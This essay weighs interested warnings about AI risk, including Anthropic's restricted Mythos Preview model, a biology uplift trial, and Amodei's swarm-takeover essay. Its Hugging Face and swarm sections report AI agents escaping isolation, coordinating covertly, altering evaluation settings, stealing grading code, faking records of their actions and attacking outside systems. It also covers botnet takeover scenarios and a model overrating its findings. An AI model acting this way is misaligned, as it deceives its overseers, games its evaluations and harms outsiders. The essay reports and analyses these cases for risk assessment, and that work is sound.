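Interested parties helped promote both the idea of a missile gap and, eventually, the ban on CFCs. The important difference was that independent scientists could measure ozone and publish what they found, while only a few officials could count missiles. AI is somewhere in between, because outsiders can test a company's released models but need its permission to test unreleased ones.

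### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It immediately released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by three larger ones in stages, ending with the full version in November. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company was raising money that year. It created a profit-making arm in March and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July.

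The warning about GPT-2 did not hold up well. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 of computing power, so holding the model back could no longer prevent much. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public.

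However, OpenAI had said only that GPT-2 could be misused, so the absence of a disaster did not prove it wrong. The delayed release also made the warning harder to test, because the delay might have prevented some misuse. The broader prediction came true with later models, which people now use for spam and impersonation on a large scale. Amodei and Jack Clark worked on GPT-2 before they helped found Anthropic, and critics recalled that precedent when Anthropic held back a model of its own.

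### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists some of the announcement's "hair-raising anecdotes", including 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser and a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

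Anthropic had a good deal to gain. It promised up to $100 million in free use, but it had also set a price for the model and was six months from publishing its share prospectus. If critics are right that danger makes a product look powerful, calling a model too good at hacking to release also advertises it.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new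 AISI tests* that in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed. But nobody was defending the first network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the research group Epoch AI looked at them separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well and that its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI found that part of this comparison relied on an early version of Mythos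 Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities that became public was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just provided a lot of free computing power to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The best counterexample is curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

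### How few flaws had been fixed?

The security company VulnCheck made the harshest criticism in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that Anthropic listed 37,966 findings in open-source software but marked only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported the criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and said that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment.

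*Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, compares these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and points out that the 217 are the findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 flaws for which the software's maintainers had released a repair, whether or not they had replied to the report. The 37,966 were only candidates, most of which no person had examined. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, so a fairer measure of the repair rate is 629 out of 5,087, or about 12 percent.

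That rate is still low, partly because many of the reports were recent. Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs. Even if all 629 repairs in November were for flaws reported by May, about three-fifths of those early reports would have led to no known repair after five months. Some may have been duplicates that needed none, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

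Anthropic also says that 94.2 percent of the findings that outside security firms reviewed were real, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376, about one in six. The 94.2 percent includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. In October, Anthropic admitted in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough people to check what its models found. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all the findings. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic, Curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine.

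The clearest sign of exaggeration is in the severity ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. If the same gap held for all the findings, there would be about 44 percent fewer serious flaws than Claude's ratings imply. This matters because Anthropic launched the project by announcing thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. But the exaggeration may not have been deliberate, because a model can overrate its own findings without anyone at the company telling it to.

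The low number of repairs is a better criticism of Project Glasswing than of the warning, because a real flaw is more dangerous while it remains unrepaired. VulnCheck's other figure is more relevant to the danger. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities it knew Anthropic had found, attackers had used only two. Yet Anthropic had restricted the model and told maintainers about flaws privately to keep attackers from using them. One would expect such a low number whether the precautions worked or the flaws were useless to attackers.

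The open-source figures also leave out flaws that partner companies found in their own products. Anthropic said in May that a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Outsiders are least able to check this part of the record, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are both partners in the project and investors in Anthropic.

The critics have interests too. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article with an advertisement. KIberblick itself runs a small AI service that looks for flaws. Readers can redo the arithmetic from Anthropic's dashboard, so they don't have to trust either critic on it.

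### Could AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In one of the company's own tests, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Warnings like this make a company look powerful and responsible, and help biosecurity groups raise money.

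Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

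That counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. So few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain each difference. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

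The trial does not strictly contradict Anthropic, which had said only that it could not rule out the danger. A claim that weak is hard to get wrong, so the company deserves little credit if the danger later proves real. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic made the stronger claim that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make such weapons. The trial cannot test that claim, because those models are more than a year newer than the ones tested. The trial also studied novices, and a trained biologist might get more or less out of the same help.

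### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

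OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix see an ordinary failure of corporate security. They argue that the word "agent" treats software, human labour, security arrangements and hardware as one thing acting by itself, which hides the people who made the decisions. Before the break-in, Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* had argued that if software escapes control and does damage, its makers have built a bad product incompetently and should face prosecution. California took a similar view when it sued OpenAI in November, saying that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

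Both accounts can be true, because a company can be to blame for failing to contain a dangerous system. California's case depends on part of the warning, because OpenAI could have foreseen the attack only if agents like these were prone to attack outsiders when they got the chance. Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them broke in. A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI had set them to work on hacking, so their behaviour is less surprising than it would be in agents given an unrelated task.

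The two accounts differ more about the future. If the problem was careless security, companies that isolate their agents competently should have no further break-ins, even as the agents improve. If the problem is control, more capable agents will escape from systems that competent engineers thought were secure. The unauthorized message board is some evidence for the second account, but one incident at a company with weak safeguards isn't enough to decide between them.

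The incident supports one step in Bostrom's argument, that a system may pursue a goal its designers did not intend and seek access to other computers to achieve it. But METR describes the agents' goal as getting information about a test score, and its account of this motive gives no reason to think they were trying to preserve themselves or gain lasting power.

### What the record can support

| Claim | Who stood to gain | Who checked | Result |
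|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs destroy the ozone layer | DuPont, once it could sell substitutes | Atmospheric scientists | True |
| The Soviet Union is far ahead in missiles | The Air Force, its contractors, Kennedy and Khrushchev | Analysts with satellite photographs | False |
| GPT-2 could spread deception on a large scale | OpenAI | OpenAI and outside researchers | Little sign of misuse, though later models proved useful for it |
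| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Anthropic | AI Security Institute, Epoch AI, VulnCheck, curl's maintainers | Confirmed for exploiting, unclear for finding, with severity overstated |
| AI could help novices make biological weapons | AI companies and biosecurity groups | Hong and colleagues | No significant help from mid-2025 models, in a small trial |
| AI agents could do serious harm that nobody asked for | OpenAI and safety groups | METR | Agents attacked an outside company, but people disagree about the cause |

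This table can't give a reliable success rate, because its six cases are well-known ones that somebody managed to check, and a different selection would give a different rate. The ozone warning came from scientists with no commercial stake, and DuPont resisted it for years, so it hardly counts as a success for interested warnings. Even if the six were a random sample and three had proved correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent.

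The AI claims in the table are also much smaller than the claim that AI could cause human extinction. People could check them because they concerned particular models and harms that would appear within months. To wipe out humanity, AI would have to gain power over the physical world, keep that power while people tried to take it back, and do enough damage to kill everyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did none of this, and Mythos Preview has shown only that it can take over an undefended simulated network.

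## How would one weigh a single warning from start to finish?

Amodei's warning that AI agents could soon take over the internet is a good example because it has a deadline and his company has a great deal to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he gives two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" by building a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and that it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

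In the essay, Amodei proposes three things. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says none of this means halting training. He thinks spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

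*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and promised the same access at OpenAI. Other responses were scornful. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) advised treating people at the AI frontier as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

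### Say what would make it false

Amodei's wording is hard to refute, because a swarm could be capable of something and never do it. "Taking over the entire internet" is vague too. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify made this point to Axios, in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. A version that could turn out false might read:

*By 12 September 2027, some AI company will have agents that can seize 100 million devices, of many makes and on many networks, and keep most of them for a month while the owners try to remove them.*

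The internet has billions of devices, so this is easier than what Amodei described, and if this claim is false, his is too. It is still well beyond what criminals have done. In 2024 the US Justice Department said that one very large botnet, 911 S5, had used 19 million internet addresses. Amodei was describing what would happen at the current pace, so the claim should apply only if the companies don't slow down.

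The outages of November 2026 showed why the wording matters. They hit American banks, airlines and Microsoft's services. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reported that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed "the SI", meaning super intelligence. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unrelated. Banks and the National Security Agency told Congress that organizations had overloaded their own systems by rushing out repairs for flaws that AI had found (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Mullin said he was 98 percent certain that it was not a cyberattack. Anyone who remembered Amodei as saying that AI would soon break the internet could count the outages as a successful prediction. Under the version above, they don't count,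 because no agents seized anything.

### List what the speaker gains and loses

Sixty-seven days after the essay, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A 1 percent change in that valuation is $15 billion, so even a slight effect on investors would matter.

It is harder to say which way the effect would go. The warning makes Anthropic's technology look powerful and its management look responsible. A slowdown would also suit a company that was ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But investors who pay $1.5 trillion for a company are paying for fast growth. Amodei also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. That admission could help anyone who sues the company, and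 permanent evaluators may find more incidents.

Karpf objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That is a fair comment on his priorities but weak evidence about his beliefs, because someone who expected a disaster within a year would have good reason to raise money before it came.

### Separate the argument from the request for trust

Readers can accept that swarms of agents misbehave without trusting Amodei, because Franzen describes what investigators found at OpenAI. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate them, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and faked some records of their own actions. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the group. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had earlier left about 18,000 posts on a dormant German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers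 and ways around their restrictions. Researchers found that such agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, and hundreds of malicious packages there were linked to them.

The essay has much less detail on how a swarm would spread from one company to the whole internet. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown his reasoning. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gave Sabin a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and anyone using an open one has to pay for the computing.

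Lee's objection is strong if the swarm must do the reasoning for every machine it controls, but weaker if the agents write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine on its own. Researchers at the firm Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel adds that agents would need to break into only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect.

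Spreading to machines is easier than staying on them, though, because their owners can disconnect and repair them. Sharp points out that most large companies and banks keep backups that are cut off from any network. The word "persistent" is therefore the least supported part of Amodei's warning.

The deadline is the part of Amodei's warning that readers have to take on trust. He gives no calculation for it, and it depends on how fast unreleased models are improving, which he can see but outsiders can't.

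### Ask how likely the warning was anyway

Amodei has voiced worries about AI, publicly or semi-publicly, for thirteen years. He published a long essay on its risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, and returned to the subject in June. Given that history, he was almost certain to publish some warning in the autumn of 2026, whatever his company's latest tests had shown. This raises *s*, the chance that he would have warned whatever the facts, and makes another warning less informative.

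This warning was less predictable. In January Amodei had still called substantially slowing the technology untenable, and by September he was asking for it. New evidence could explain the change, but so could the growing support for a slowdown among others in the industry. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) already described industry-wide agreement on a slowdown and quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Coxon resigned a few days later. By the time Amodei wrote, silence might have been harder to explain than a warning. A trusting reader could reasonably put *s* at 0.5 and a suspicious one at 0.95.

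### Find judges with a different stake

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree. They are the arguments each side gives and how well it answers the other, how many other experts agree, what independent judges think of each expert's competence, the experts' interests, and their track records.

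Goldman warned against simply counting how many people agree. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever the guru said, true or false, their agreement is no further evidence. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis are not Amodei's followers, but they run competing companies that could all save money by slowing down together. Altman's post also endorsed the remedy without saying that a swarm could take over the internet.

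The security specialists are better judges of that. Most of the specialists Sabin quotes work for firms that sell protection, so fear of swarms is good for their business. Notch and Dhamani speak against that interest when they play the threat down, so their doubts deserve more weight than the alarm of Madduluri, whose opinion serves his interest. But the specialists have not seen the unreleased models. Amodei has seen Anthropic's, but he is not a security specialist, so neither side is expert in the whole question.

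METR knows the Hugging Face attack better than most outsiders. Its findings support Amodei's account of what the agents did, but they do not show that a later swarm could hold the internet. METR also has a stake in Amodei's remedy, since he names it as an example of the evaluators he wants companies to admit.

On Amodei's track record, Sharp lists three earlier alarms: GPT-2, a 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs, and the 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Only the GPT-2 alarm has been properly tested, and it did badly. The last has no date. Sharp omits a more useful case, Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* said AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". He was right about the direction but his date was too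 early, which is a reason to be wary of a forecast of 6 to 12 months.

### Judge the remedy separately

A reader can believe in the swarm and still reject Amodei's plan. Karpf asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply to work there, while evaluators paid the same would depend on the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the law places them in the banks. Amodei's November plan would write evaluators into federal law, which would address part of this complaint but not the part about pay.

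Limits on the pace of AI progress raise a different problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The request could be a ruse even if the danger is real. Legislators could address both the danger and the doubts about the companies' motives by having officials run the talks on slowing down.

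The remedy also has to fit the danger. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI might catch a swarm that starts there, but they could do nothing about criminals who run open models on their own computers. Anthropic says it has seen attackers switch to such models after Claude's safeguards got in their way. Someone mainly worried about a botnet might prefer to spend the money on repairing software.

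### Put numbers on it

Suppose two readers both start by giving the rewritten claim a 5 percent chance. They first consider the public record of the incidents, then Amodei's word, then the specialists' doubts. The Hugging Face incident is both public evidence and one of Amodei's reasons, so to avoid counting it twice, they should give his word weight only for what he knows that they don't.

The likelihood ratio for Amodei's word is calculated from *s*, again assuming that the private evidence is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.2). That assumption is generous, given how little he can know about the internet's defences. The other ratios are invented, but a sensible person could hold any of them. The suspicious reader gives the incidents less weight because OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had turned off some of their safeguards.

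| Evidence | Trusting reader: ratio | Trusting reader: estimate | Suspicious reader: ratio | Suspicious reader: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 5% | | 5% |
| Public record of the incidents | 3 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Amodei's word | 1.5 | 19.1% | 1.03 | 7.5% |
| Specialists' doubts | 0.8 | 15.9% | 0.5 | 3.9% |

The readers end up at about 16 and 4 percent, and their different levels of trust in Amodei explain only a small part of that gap. If the suspicious reader trusted him as much as the trusting reader does, the estimate of 3.9 percent would rise only to 5.6. It would reach 13.6 if the suspicious reader trusted him completely, with *s* at 0. Most of the disagreement is about what the incidents mean and how good the specialists' objections are, and the two readers could argue about both without discussing Anthropic's financial interests.

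Even a 4 percent chance is high for an event that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the ability led to $200 billion of damage one time in ten, the suspicious reader should expect a loss of about $800 million and the trusting reader about $3.2 billion, so both have reason to want better defences.

### What could settle it by September 2027

A real takeover would settle the matter, but a year without one would change little. If capable agents had a 10 percent chance of carrying one out by the deadline, the absence of an attack would lower the trusting reader's estimate from 16 to about 15 percent and the suspicious reader's from 3.9 to 3.5 percent. Critics who declare Amodei refuted in September 2027 merely because no takeover has happened will be claiming too much.

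A trial would be far more informative. An organization that no AI company pays could build a large, isolated copy of a varied network, have security teams defend it, and release the strongest available agents inside it. It would publish the criterion for success beforehand, which is that the agents must seize most of the machines and still hold them after a month. The British institute's simulation, which Claude Mythos Preview captured in the spring, had no defenders.

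Suppose the agents would succeed in such a trial 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 4 percent of the time if it is false. A failure would lower the two readers' estimates to about 4 and 1 percent, close enough for most purposes. One success would raise them to 79 and 45 percent, which would widen the gap, because the suspicious reader would still wonder whether the copy was realistic. The readers would need a second success to agree. If a different team built its own network and got the same result, their estimates would rise to 99 and 94 percent.

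### Claims that nobody could check afterwards

No trial can test whether AI will cause human extinction, and nobody would be left to confirm the warning if it came true. Another year of survival wouldn't refute it either, since the disaster could still come later. Readers therefore have to judge the warning more by its arguments, and by smaller predictions that should come true first if those arguments are sound.

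Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that within ten years agents will be able to seize large networks and resist removal, and a 5 percent chance that extinction follows if they can. If there is no other route to extinction, the risk is 1.5 percent. Two successful trials would raise the 30 percent close to 100 and the total risk close to 5 percent. The chance of extinction if agents have this ability would stay at 5 percent, because a botnet surviving for a month is little evidence of whether AI could defeat people in the physical world. To revise that estimate, the reader would need further predictions about, for example, whether agents can obtain money and equipment without human help, or make a weapon in a laboratory.

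Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable". That is wrong about the botnet but a reasonable challenge to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years. Hubinger could answer it by naming results that would lower the figure if they appeared by next September. If someone who gives such an estimate can't name any, listeners can judge it only by the argument and the person's word.
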